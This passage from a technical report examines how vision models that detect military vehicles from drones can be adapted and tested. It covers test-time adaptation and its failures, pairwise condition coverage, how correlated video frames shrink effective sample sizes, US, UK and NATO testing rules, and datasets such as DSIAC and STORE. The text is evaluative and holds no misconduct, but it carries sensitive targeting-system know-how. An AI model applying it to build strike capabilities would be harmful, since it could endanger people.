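4. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. The change takes effect with the next batch.

Suppose a classifier has one feature, with γ = 1 and β = 0, and gives "truck" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(γx̄ + β)). A batch has two patches, with x̄ = 1 and x̄ = −1. Their truck probabilities are 73% and 27%, and each prediction has an entropy of 0.58. The slope of the average entropy is −0.20 for γ and zero for β. A step of size 1 raises γ to 1.20, which changes the probabilities to 77% and 23% and lowers the entropy of each prediction to 0.54. The step makes both predictions more confident, whether or not they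 are right.

The method works well on artificial image damage such as noise, blur and fog. On small photographs with the most severe damage, recomputing the means and standard deviations alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the entropy steps cut it to 14.3%. The method fails when the model starts out too inaccurate. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers in street photographs before adaptation and 79.8% afterward. Another adaptation method, which also used the original training images, reduced the error rate to 38.7%.

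Streams dominated by one class are a greater danger for a drone. Suppose a feature was typically 2 for empty ground and 8 for trucks in training, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Over an empty forest, a batch contains two patches, with values of 1.5 and 2.5. Normalizing with the training statistics gives the second patch a truck probability of 30%. Normalizing with the batch's own mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.5 gives the same patch a normalized value of x̄ = 1 and a truck probability of 73%. The entropy step then raises that probability to 77%.

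Very small batches cause similar trouble, because a mean over a few images varies by chance. Minimizing the entropy of a single prediction is worse still, because the model can do it by giving all the probability to whichever class is already most likely. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues avoided both problems by using shuffled batches of 64 or 128 images, but successive frames from a drone are nearly identical and arrive in order.

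*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two later methods intended to make the updates safer. EATA skips images with uncertain predictions, which doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong. SAR looks for parameter values at which small changes hardly affect the entropy.

Most work on test-time adaptation concerns classifiers. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls it barely explored for detectors and lists collapse when adapting to one or a few images as an open question. *CD-Buffer* (2026) adapts each feature channel according to how far it has shifted, and reports better detection than earlier methods at several levels of bad weather. But *FogTTA* (October 2026) still describes existing methods as unstable in severe fog, with unreliable labels generated by the methods themselves. These problems are to be expected where fog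 has removed most of the information from an image.

### Scores tuned on labels that users won't have

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the confidence threshold, the step size and when to stop training. Researchers can use a labeled test set to see which settings work best, but a unit in a new theater won't have one, so published scores may be higher than the unit would achieve. A poor setting can also hurt ordinary training. For example, a few extra rounds of training lowered the score of Westlake's infrared ship detector.

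Some of the studies above used test labels in this way. When Fang and colleagues compared their detectors with vision-language models, they set each detector's threshold to the value that worked best on the Utah test images. This affects the precision and recall they report, such as 70% and 76% for YOLOv8, but not the AP50 scores in the table. Stein and colleagues used only uncamouflaged vehicles to decide when to stop training, but they focused on a training mix with 25% generated images because it scored best on the camouflaged test vehicles. In the infrared study, copying the styles of three datasets helped on VTUAV and slightly hurt on Kust4K, and a team without labeled thermal images would not know whether it was helping or hurting.

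A few labeled deployment images would solve this problem, but the team could also train on them. A fair test would then compare unsupervised methods with a model trained on those labels. In the 2021 ACDC tests, a model trained with 100 labels beat every unsupervised method.

### When the model in use is no longer the one tested

Test-time adaptation also undermines the tests an army runs before it relies on a model. Two drones that take off with the same model can land with different, untested ones if they fly over different ground. Changing less than 1% of the network can still do harm, since changes of that size raised the error on house numbers to 79.8%. After a mistaken strike, investigators would need either the model's saved state or every image it had processed, in their original order, to reconstruct what went wrong.

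The simplest option is to freeze the model during use. Engineers collect images, adapt a copy on the ground, test it and lock it until the next update. This delays adaptation, so the first flights in snow use a model that has not adapted to snow. Approval procedures can lengthen the delay considerably, as Pierson found with classified systems.

Each new version needs retesting in the old conditions as well as the new ones, because accuracy can improve in snow while falling in the desert. The detectors of Eker and colleagues lost at most 0.4 points on their original datasets when the team added color, gray or generated images to the training data. But those detectors kept training on the original images, which a model adapting in flight typically cannot do. Retesting in the new conditions also requires labeled images from those conditions, so even a model that adapts without labels needs them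 for testing.

Engineers could instead test the update procedure. They would replay recorded flights, including long stretches over empty ground, let the model adapt, and measure its accuracy at intervals. This would show only how the procedure behaves on flights like the recorded ones. Limiting how far γ and β can move, and restoring the tested model before every flight, would narrow the range of models the procedure can produce.

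Rollback means keeping the tested model on board and returning to it if the adapted one fails. Failure is hard to detect without labels. Entropy is useless as a warning because the method lowers it by design. A sudden rise in the share of patches reported as vehicles is more informative, as is a falling score on a small set of labeled images stored on board. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) mentions AETTA, which estimates accuracy from how much the predictions disagree when random parts of the network are switched off. Another option is to compare the adapted model with the tested one, but successful adaptation also changes predictions, so disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

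For choosing targets, updates that are frozen and retested before use therefore seem safer, though they arrive later. Live adaptation is easier to justify when a person checks every detection and a false one wastes only a few seconds, but it could still cause the model to miss vehicles, which nobody would then look for.

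## Choosing which conditions to test and how many images each needs

Retesting an adapted model requires labeled images from the new conditions. Even a short list of terrains, seasons and kinds of weather produces more combinations than an army could film, so an evaluator has to choose a sample of them and collect enough independent evidence in each.

### From intended use to a list of conditions

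A statement of intended use might be "find military trucks from a drone with a color camera, by day and night, all year, anywhere in the region". The evaluator lists every property in that statement that varies and could change the image. These properties are called factors, and their possible values are called levels.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | desert, grassland, farmland, forest, town |
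| Season | winter, spring, summer, autumn |
| Weather | clear, overcast, rain, falling snow, fog |
| Light | high sun, low sun, twilight, night |
| Clutter | low, medium, high |

Each level of a condition needs a measurable boundary, because two teams may mean different things by "fog". In the French fog chamber, detection scores differed greatly when visibility differed by about 5 meters. Season is a stand-in for snow, leaves and the height of the sun, so images from a snowless January don't show how a model performs in snow.

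Some combinations of conditions may be outside the intended use even if each condition is allowed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses the example of an aircraft's flight envelope, which is a set of permitted combinations of altitude and speed, not two separate ranges. Similarly, an army might approve a detector for foggy days and clear nights but not for foggy nights. Engineers call the full set of approved conditions the operational design domain.

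In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) used RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images with labeled aircraft, to find out which factors matter. They trained models without certain combinations of conditions, then compared performance on test images with and without those combinations. Biome (natural landscape type) and hour of day affected both precision and recall, with p-values below 0.003. Image resolution also affected both, but the camera's viewing angle affected neither.

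Season affected only recall, with a p-value of 0.04. This is weak evidence, because ten independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 40% of the time. Season may also matter less for aircraft parked on cleared concrete than for trucks in a field.

### Environmental standards written for equipment

Armies already have official lists of environments, but they wrote them to make sure equipment survives. US Army Regulation 70-38 is the best known. Its 1979 edition, *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Extreme Climatic Conditions*, covers tanks, helicopters, radios and optical equipment such as rangefinders. According to Spears and Stullenbarger, who both worked in US military testing, that edition has seven climate types, defined by daily ranges of temperature, humidity and sunlight. They argue that these atmospheric conditions alone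 are not enough even for equipment. The current edition, *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Worldwide Use* (2020), requires developers to consider a full range of environmental factors.

MIL-STD-810, the Pentagon's standard for environmental tests, contains laboratory methods for heat, cold, rain, blowing sand, salt fog and vibration. NATO's equivalent is STANAG 4370 and its supporting publications. A camera passes a rain test if it keeps working when wet, even if software can't find a truck in the images it takes through the rain.

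Climate types are also too broad to describe what a camera records. Pale dunes, black volcanic rock and a desert town can all have the same hot, dry climate. A deciduous forest looks very different in July and January, but equipment used there may need to meet only one climate standard. Climate standards are still useful for thermal cameras, because temperature and sunlight determine how the target and background heat up.

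Biome maps correspond more closely to what images show. *FairRSFM* (2026), a benchmark for satellite image models, labels every image with one of 14 biomes and merges them into six groups for its main results, so that biomes with few images don't dominate. A biome label still doesn't record whether there was snow on the ground when the image was taken.

### 1,200 combinations and 25 tests

The five factors in the table give 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,200 combinations. Programs with many settings also have too many combinations to test, so many software engineers use pairwise testing. A pairwise plan includes every pair of levels from different factors at least once. According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), this works for software because interactions between only a few settings cause most failures.

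Interactions between conditions matter for cameras too. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) describe a road accident in which a camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky. The camera could have passed every test with white trucks against dark backgrounds and dark trucks against bright skies.

The table contains 175 pairs of levels. Terrain and weather have five levels each, so covering their pairs alone takes at least 25 tests. In this case 25 are enough for all the factors:

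1. Number the levels of each factor from 0, and test every terrain i with every weather state j.
2. In each test, use season i + j, light level i + 2j and clutter level i + 3j, subtracting 5 until the result is between 0 and 4.
3. If the result has no matching level, such as season 4, choose any level of that factor.

Pairwise testing saves less fieldwork than it appears to, because the team still has to visit every terrain in every season, which takes 20 visits spread over a year. It mainly reduces the number of weather, light and clutter conditions that the team must wait for or set up on each visit.

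The plan's 25 tests also miss most combinations of three levels, covering at most 250 of the 723, or 35%. A thermal detector might fail only on clear winter nights, when a cold sky and a cold truck produce an unusual image. The plan would include clear winter weather, winter nights and clear nights, but perhaps never a clear winter night. Covering every combination of three levels would take between 100 and 125 tests. Adding only the few combinations that physics or past failures suggest are dangerous would require fewer tests.

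Evaluators can also remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant, such as summer snowfall in a lowland desert. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) did this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Removing states that could not lead to a conflict reduced the number of combinations by 60%, to 76,416. The existing tests covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%, down from 3.36% because many of the tests had been in the discarded states. A coverage percentage therefore means little without a list of the combinations used to calculate it.

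### Conditions that are missing from the training data

A similar count can show whether a model is about to meet unfamiliar conditions. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for this. Let S be the set of pairs of levels in the training data and T the set of pairs in the deployment data. The measure is

number of pairs in T but not in S ÷ number of pairs in T.

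The measure is 0 if the training data contains every pair of conditions found in deployment and 1 if it contains none of them. Calculating it requires only a description of the deployment conditions, so a team can often do this before it has any deployment images. Lanus, Lee and Freeman mention a sponsor with a model trained in the desert and a mission coming up in the Arctic. The team could use the model, choose another with better coverage, collect images to fill the gaps, or have people check the output in conditions the training data doesn't cover.

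The best-known test of the measure uses aerial images of aircraft in California. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell whether an image contained a plane, using about 22,000 images from Southern California. They then tested it on about 10,000 images from Northern California, where it was 93% accurate, 5 percentage points below the target.

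Each image was described by 12 measures of color and brightness, each divided into three levels, and every level was paired with "plane" or "no plane", giving 72 possible pairs. The southern images contained 60 of these pairs and the northern images 67. Eight of the 67 northern pairs (12%) were missing from the south, but only one of the 60 southern pairs (2%) was missing from the north. All the missing pairs involved planes. The percentages of missing pairs correctly indicated that going from south to north would be harder than the reverse, since Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, report that a model trained in the north lost no accuracy in the south.

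Cody and colleagues then looked for northern images with missing combinations of five levels and added them to the training set.

| Northern images added | Accuracy, chosen images | Accuracy, same number at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| 146, missing combinations that include the class | 96% | 95% |
| 157, any missing combinations | 97% | 95% |

The advantage of choosing images is less certain than the table suggests. The team removed the added images from the test set, which meant removing unusual and probably difficult cases when the images were chosen, but mostly ordinary cases when they were random. If the original model had misclassified all 157 chosen images, removing them alone would have raised its accuracy by about 1.5 points. The results with random images are good evidence that a small number of local images can help, which fits the findings from Utah and *ACDC*.

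The experiment used color statistics, not terrain or season, and two regions of one state are a weak test of the measure. The measure also counts a pair as covered if it appears once, although one snow image is hardly enough to train a detector to work in snow. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) used several older machine-learning methods to study how the frequency of combinations affects performance. Uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect.

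Object class should be one of the factors, as it was in the California experiment. Counting the images for each combination of factors can then reveal a possible shortcut, such as snow that appears only with tanks.

### How many trials each condition needs

A trial is one independent chance to detect a target, such as one drone pass over one truck. For an expected detection rate p and a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the number of trials is

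n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e².

If the expected rate is 80% and the margin is 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025 = 246 trials. A margin of 10 points needs 62.

With 246 trials per test, the full matrix would take 295,200 trials and the pairwise plan 6,150. A team that can't run that many could run 50 trials in each of the pairwise plan's 25 tests, or 1,250 in total. Every terrain and every weather state appears in five of the tests, so each would have 250 trials, enough to estimate the average detection rate in forest, or in fog, within about 5 percentage points. The rate for a single test, such as foggy forest at night in autumn, would be uncertain by about 11 points.

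False alarms need a separate calculation because their number depends on how much ground the detector searches. If a detector produces none in A square kilometers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ A per square kilometer, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate in towns is below 0.1 per square kilometer, a team would need to search 30 square kilometers of town without a false alarm, and close-up images of trucks add almost nothing to that area.

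### Why 300 frames can count as two

A drone that films a truck for ten seconds records about 300 frames, which seems to be more than enough. But the truck, the light and the background hardly change during the pass, so a detector that misses the truck in one frame will probably miss it in others. If the outcomes of any two frames from the same pass have a correlation ρ, then m frames contain as much information about the detection rate as

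m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames count as 300 ÷ 150.5, or about two. A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. At a detection rate of 80%, it means that after a miss in one frame, the chance of a miss in another is 60% instead of 20%.

If the evaluator treated the frames as independent, the margin of error would appear to be 4.5 points. With two effective trials it is about 55 points, so the pass provides almost no information about the detection rate. Filming for longer doesn't help, because the effective number of trials can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. At the same correlation, Westlake's 940 frames of one frigate would also count as two trials.

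Collecting more passes solves this, and a few labeled frames from each are enough. Ten frames from one pass count as 1.8 trials, so 136 passes with ten labeled frames each provide the 246 trials. Labeling all 300 frames from each pass would reduce the number of passes only to 124 but increase the number of labeled frames from 1,360 to 37,200.

The evaluator can estimate ρ from how much the detection rate varies between passes. For long passes, the standard deviation of those rates is about √[ρ × p × (1 − p)], where p is the average rate. If the average rate is 80% and the standard deviation is 28 points, ρ is about 0.5.

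Passes on the same day also share weather, ground temperature and often parked trucks. A hundred passes on one foggy morning measure performance in that morning's conditions, which may not match performance in thicker fog. The evaluator should therefore spread the passes over many days and keep each site and day entirely in either the training or the test data.

### Reporting results by condition

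A single average depends on how often each condition occurred during the test. The table shows hypothetical results from 1,000 independent passes in a season of mostly good weather.

| Weather | Passes | Detected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 552 | 92% | 90–94% |
| Overcast | 250 | 220 | 88% | 83–91% |
| Rain | 100 | 75 | 75% | 66–82% |
| Falling snow | 30 | 15 | 50% | 33–67% |
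| Fog | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15–52% |
| All | 1,000 | 868 | 87% | 85–89% |

The 87% average has a narrow interval, but the same detector would average 67% in a place where the five kinds of weather were equally common. If the army requires 80% in every condition, the detector meets the requirement in clear and overcast weather and fails it in snow and fog. The result in rain is undecided because its interval includes 80%, and more test images taken in rain are needed to settle it.

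The report should also include the worst condition's score, but that score is usually too pessimistic when there are many small groups. Suppose a detector's true rate is 80% in all 25 tests of the pairwise plan. By chance, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 60% with 20 trials per test, or about 75% with 246. An evaluator who finds one bad condition should therefore repeat that test with new passes before concluding that the condition is the cause. Merging small groups, as *FairRSFM* does, also reduces the effect of chance, but it can hide a real failure in one of the merged groups.

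### What US, UK and NATO rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. Testers must have a test dataset that shares no images with the training data and that developers never receive. The dataset must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data, but it may be partly or entirely synthetic.

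The manual also requires testers to define the operational space, collect evidence about performance across all of it, and set criteria for whether the test data is adequate. One suggested criterion is the presence or absence of feature interactions in the test data compared with the operational environment, which is very close to the measure of Lanus, Freeman and colleagues. The Pentagon's operational test office, which issued the manual, also funded Lanus and Freeman's 2025 work. The manual sets no minimum number of conditions, trials or correct detections, and it doesn't explain how to count correlated frames.

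Weapons that select and engage targets without further human action must also satisfy DoD Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing to show that they work as expected in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt. Guidebooks explain how to carry out what the manuals require, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. A later guidebook from the US Department of Defense (2025) covers autonomous systems.

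British rules are more explicit about the limits of the operating conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, distinguishes between what teams must do and what they should do. They must:

- describe the operating context in the requirements, including the distribution of training and test data;
- test across the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases;
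- demonstrate that the system behaves safely when conditions fall outside that domain;
- test both old and new behavior after an update, and monitor whether the system is still operating in approved conditions.

The directive only recommends measuring how much of the domain the tests cover. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The second part of the directive, which contains guidance, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, considers it too early to prescribe how to resolve the differences between testing AI and testing ordinary software.

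NATO members have committed to six principles for military AI, including reliability, but NATO has published less about how to test them. *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023) reported that the alliance planned to finish a certification standard by the end of that year, but the British directive still described it as under development in November 2024.

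CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) recommends testing a military AI system again before every redeployment to a different operational environment. For a detector trained in the desert, that would mean collecting labeled images of snow before the first winter mission, when such images are hardest to get. The white paper is non-binding, and American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed it after nearly two years of discussion.

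## Test centers and field campaigns

An evaluator who needs images of trucks in snow, jungle and desert has to find a place with each, bring the trucks there and wait for suitable weather. Armies have long run test sites in extreme climates, mainly to find out whether equipment survives. These sites can also be used for vision tests, but they lack many ordinary landscapes.

### Desert, Arctic and jungle

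The US Army has three outdoor test centers for extreme climates, all under Yuma Proving Ground. Equipment that soldiers will use typically goes through all three, according to the Army's *YPG partners to conduct environmental research at all three test sites*.

Yuma Test Center, in the Arizona desert, is probably the easiest site to schedule. ATEC, the Army's test command, advertises 360 flying days a year there and 200 miles of driving courses. The site suits tests of thermal cameras because desert ground heats and cools a great deal each day. But the weather that allows so much flying also makes it a poor site for tests in fog.

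The Arctic Regions Test Center at Fort Greely, Alaska, has snow, deep cold and a low winter sun, but these conditions are not guaranteed on any given date. Schauer (2025), in *All-Range Tactical Clothing system tested at Yuma Test Center*, reports that an early spring in Alaska forced the Army to move a test of cold-weather clothing to a refrigerated chamber at Yuma. A vision test would have been harder to move, because the chamber has no snow-covered landscape to film.

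The Tropic Regions Test Center has sites in Panama and Suriname. *The true austere tropics* (Henderson, 2026) describes three layers of tree canopy, muddy roads and torrential rain. The center has tested sensors, and its site at Afobaka in Suriname has a landing strip for drones. The center also has facilities in Hawaii, but the climate there doesn't meet the Army's definition of tropical because the temperature drops too low whenever there is enough rain.

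An aerial test in dense jungle would mostly measure how much the leaves hide. With 6 square meters of randomly scattered leaves above each square meter of ground, only about 5% of a vehicle is visible from directly above. Tests along roads and in clearings would be more useful for training, because vehicles there are visible against the kind of green background that gave Maven's models trouble in the Philippines.

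The Army chose these centers for their extreme conditions, so they don't cover milder environments such as wet farmland, a deciduous forest in autumn or a European town. Much of Ukraine looks little like any of the three centers for most of the year.

All three centers have tested the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, most recently in Panama, according to the U.S. Army's *Combat vehicle testing at Yuma Proving Ground essential to Army continuous transformation*. *Yuma Proving Ground and Arctic Regions Command Groups visit Tropic Regions* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Yuma staff were supporting the vehicle in the jungle in March 2026. On October 1, the U.S. Army reported a major counter-drone test at Yuma.

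Private developers also gained easier access to military ranges in 2026. In August the Army opened sites in Utah, Arizona, Mississippi, Michigan and Morocco to companies, including those with no existing government partnership (Sampson, 2026, *Army opens test ranges to private industry*). *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026) reported in October that the Air Force is joining the effort. The Army doesn't guarantee a particular place or date, and none of its five sites is in the Arctic or in jungle. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Army plans some winter testing outside Alaska, at Camp Ripley, Minnesota.

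### Weather indoors

A climate chamber can produce many kinds of weather on demand. The largest is the main hall of the McKinley Climatic Laboratory in Florida. It is about 77 meters wide, 79 meters deep and 21 meters high, and its temperature can range from −54 to 74°C, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Staff make rain with spray nozzles and snow with the machines ski resorts use, Aerospace Testing International reports. An official told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the laboratory can produce any extreme weather "on any given day", though Aerospace Testing International mentions a few exceptions.

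A test program can take months even when testers can choose the weather. An F-35B fighter arrived at McKinley in September 2014 for six months of tests in fog, freezing rain, snow and other conditions, according to Mobility Engineering's *F-35 Gets Cold Treatment in Step Toward IOC Remedy*.

For a visible-light camera, a 79-meter hall can simulate much longer distances. Fog with a visibility of 160 meters removes as much contrast across the hall as fog with a visibility of 2 kilometers does at 1 kilometer. A lens with a thirteenth of the focal length makes a truck in the hall look as small as it would at 1 kilometer. But the hall, like the French fog chamber and the German rain hall, has no fields, trees or buildings that a detector could mistake for the truck.

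Thermal tests are harder to do indoors. In a chamber held at constant temperature, a truck eventually reaches the same temperature as the floor, walls and ceiling and disappears from the thermal image. Outdoors, the reflection of a cold, clear sky can preserve some contrast, but a chamber has no such sky. Chambers are therefore useful for reproducing thermal crossover but poorly suited to measuring how well a detector works on an ordinary night.

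No site can produce fog over several kilometers of real ground on a chosen date, or heavy snowfall in a forest, or a clear, freezing night after a day of rain.

### A collection campaign, step by step

Military engineers have long recorded how vehicles look to different sensors, which they call collecting signatures. The Eglin Signature Data Center in Florida has one of the larger American archives. Knight (2020), in *Infrared Imagery Datasets*, describes how its recordings vary the state of the vehicle, the viewing angle, the hour and the background. A campaign for a vision model can follow much the same procedure:

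1. Assemble the target vehicles, along with civilian vehicles that a model might confuse with them.
2. Record each vehicle in several states. The Eglin recordings include cold vehicles with the engine off, parked vehicles with the engine running, and vehicles that have been driving.
3. Lay out routes at several distances and in front of different backgrounds. Driving in a circle shows every side of the vehicle to a fixed camera.
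4. Mount the cameras together and aim them at the same point, so that one person's labels can serve for all of them after alignment.
5. Film throughout the day and night, including the hours when thermal contrast vanishes.
6. Log temperature, sunlight, wind, humidity and visibility. Start before filming, because the ground and the vehicles retain heat from earlier hours.
7. Put a satellite positioning receiver on every vehicle and synchronize its clock with the cameras. At 16 kilometers per hour, a clock error of one second shifts the recorded position by 4.5 meters, over half the length of a truck.
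8. Film the same ground without vehicles to measure false alarms.
9. Label some frames by hand, let tracking software fill in the rest, and check the boxes against the recorded positions.
10. Set aside whole sites and days for testing before giving anyone the training images.

A campaign can follow such a procedure carefully and still capture only one kind of weather. *MineInsight* (2025) contains footage of landmines along three tracks, each about 15 meters long, and a minute-by-minute weather log covering both the placement of the mines and the filming. The sky was overcast throughout. The log lets users interpret the thermal images, but the dataset has no images of the mines after a morning of sun.

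Releasing test data allows outside scrutiny but sacrifices secrecy. Much of the Eglin archive is classified, and contractors need a government sponsor to request any of it. *ROBIN*, an earlier French project, gave developers unclassified images, correct labels and common metrics, and organized competitions between their algorithms.

### The night-vision laboratory's image set

The US Army's night-vision laboratory recorded the best-known public collection of military thermal images. Researchers often call it DSIAC, after the Pentagon information center that distributes it. Its earlier distributor, SENSIAC, announced unlimited public release from August 1, 2008. DSIAC's 185-gigabyte download includes weather data and the calculated temperature difference between each target and its background.

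The laboratory filmed ten vehicles, as well as slow and fast pedestrians. Each vehicle drove around a circle 100 meters across at about 16 kilometers per hour, and the cameras filmed it for a minute at each of nine distances from 1 to 5 kilometers. A lap takes about 70 seconds, so each video covers most of the viewing angles. A mid-wave infrared camera recorded by day and night, and a visible-light camera recorded only by day.

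All of this took place in one valley of dry scrubland, with unobstructed views and favorable conditions. The collection has no snow, forest, rain, fog or town. It covers perhaps two or three of the 1,200 combinations of terrain, season, weather, light and clutter in the earlier example. The 32,400 thermal frames of each vehicle come from only 18 videos. If frames from the same video have a correlation of 0.5, the 32,400 frames contain as much information as about 36 independent trials.

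Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi (2023), in *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields*, show how much a careless split of this collection can inflate a detector's scores. They trained detectors on frames from the videos at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometers, then tested them on other frames from those videos and on the videos from the distances in between. The scores are mAP at 50% overlap.

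| Distance | Other frames of this video in training? | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.5 km | no | 96.6 | 88.8 |
| 2 km | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2.5 km | no | 44.8 | 54.2 |
| 3 km | yes | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| 3.5 km | no | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| 4 km | yes | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| 4.5 km | no | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| 5 km | yes | 75.7 | 71.9 |

Both detectors did far better on training videos at 5 kilometers than on new videos at 4.5 kilometers. They also did worse at 2.5 kilometers than at 3.5, although the vehicles were closer and appeared larger. Poster and colleagues suggest the background explains this. The camera's view of the valley is the same from 3 to 4.5 kilometers, so the detectors had trained on the background at 3.5 kilometers but not on the one at 2.5.

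To check whether YOLOv5s relied on the scene around a vehicle, the researchers cut a correctly detected vehicle out of an image and pasted copies elsewhere in the same scene. YOLOv5s missed most of the copies until the researchers also pasted a 100-by-100-pixel patch of the original surroundings. Unnatural edges around the copies could have caused some of the misses. But a custom network that could use only 49 by 49 pixels for each prediction found nearly all the copies, so the vehicles were still recognizable. The experiment is good evidence that YOLOv5s relied on the scene, even though the "new" scenes were views of the same valley.

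Public release also allowed outsiders to find mistakes in the labels. Tracking software drew most of the boxes, which sometimes drifted off distant vehicles until the next hand-labeled frame. Poster and colleagues replaced the software's boxes with ones calculated from the vehicles' recorded positions.

### STORE in France and Norway

STORE, a project to build a shared database of labeled military images and compare recognition software, is probably the largest recent European effort to collect such images. The French defense company Thales coordinates the project, whose 20 partners are companies, research institutes and universities. According to Thales' *AI-assisted optronics*, the software is meant for cameras on ground vehicles.

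The partners recorded first at a military site in Fontevraud-l'Abbaye, France, in 2024, and then at a test facility near Kongsberg, Norway. The German sensor maker HENSOLDT (2025) reports that eight partners took part in the second campaign, which was complete by May 2025. Rozouvan reports in *Hensoldt completes second data-gathering campaign for AI training database* that they filmed vehicles, drones and infantry by day and night, in snow, cloud and fog.

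*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports the first detailed test on these images. The team selected 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 labeled people and 5,269 labeled vehicles. The vehicles range from ordinary cars and vans to T-62 and T-72 tanks, armored personnel carriers and self-propelled howitzers. Trees or rain partly hide some of them. The French images show a mild climate with some rain, and the Norwegian images show snow.

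Liezenga and colleagues tested whether an army could use published models without training them on military images. They chose six versions of YOLO and two detectors of a newer type, DETR, each in several sizes. They tested every model as published and again after fine-tuning it on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. The table shows the AP50 for four of these detectors, each in its best-scoring size.

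| Model | Fine-tuned on VisDrone? | All images | From the air (France) | From the ground (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | no | 29.3 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| RT-DETR | yes | 27.3 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| YOLO-World | no | 27.1 | 15.8 | 28.3 |
| YOLO-World | yes | 20.6 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE | no | 26.2 | 16.9 | 26.2 |
| D-FINE | yes | 25.7 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| YOLO11 | no | 24.5 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO11 | yes | 16.9 | 18.8 | 10.6 |

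No model reached 30 overall, even though the models only had to tell people from vehicles, an easier task than identifying targets. A tank labeled "train" or "boat" still counted as a vehicle. The low scores came mostly from small targets. Averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, the best RT-DETR model scored 54.9 on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 7.7 on those smaller than 32 by 32.

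Comparing the scores from France and Norway can't measure the effect of snow, because all the aerial images come from France and all the ground images come from Norway. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge this flaw.

| | From the air | From the ground |
|---|---|---|
| France, mild with some rain | 654 frames, 13 videos | none |
| Norway, snow | none | 2,662 frames, 67 videos |

RT-DETR's 11-point advantage in Norway could come from the ground-level view, the larger targets, the snowy background or the particular vehicles at each site. Adding drone footage from Norway and ground footage from France would separate the effect of place from that of viewpoint. If the partners' full database already contains both, a new selection from it would be enough.

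Fine-tuning on drone images from China, which contain no French countryside and no tanks, raised RT-DETR's score on the French images by 7 points. The unfamiliar view from above, including the small size of the targets, therefore probably explains a good part of the low scores in France. The same fine-tuning lowered every model's score on the images taken from the ground.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The low scores make this plausible, but the team didn't train any model on STORE images, so the study doesn't show how much such training would raise the scores. Other factors may also have lowered them. Occasionally, the labeled box included a vehicle's gun barrel and the model's box did not, which reduced the overlap even though the model had found the vehicle. The standard settings also used images of 640 by 640 pixels. If the original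 frames were 1,920 pixels wide, a target 30 pixels wide would have shrunk to 10. Running the models on larger images might detect some of those targets without new training data.

The published results aren't broken down by snow, fog or time of day either, although the Norwegian campaign recorded all three. Comparing these conditions within the Norwegian images alone would avoid confusing place with viewpoint. STORE's images are not public, so no published model has trained on them, but outsiders also can't make the breakdown themselves or check the labels, as they did with the American collection.

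### Cost, time and waiting for weather

STORE has a budget of 23.3 million euros over 36 months, all from the European Union, according to the European Commission's *STORE* (2023). The budget also covers software research and the database, so dividing it by the number of images would greatly overstate the cost per image of a recording campaign. About a year passed between the end of filming in Norway and the presentation of the first detailed test in May 2026. An army that needs a snow model for the coming winter can't wait that long, although a team under wartime pressure would presumably work faster than a research consortium.

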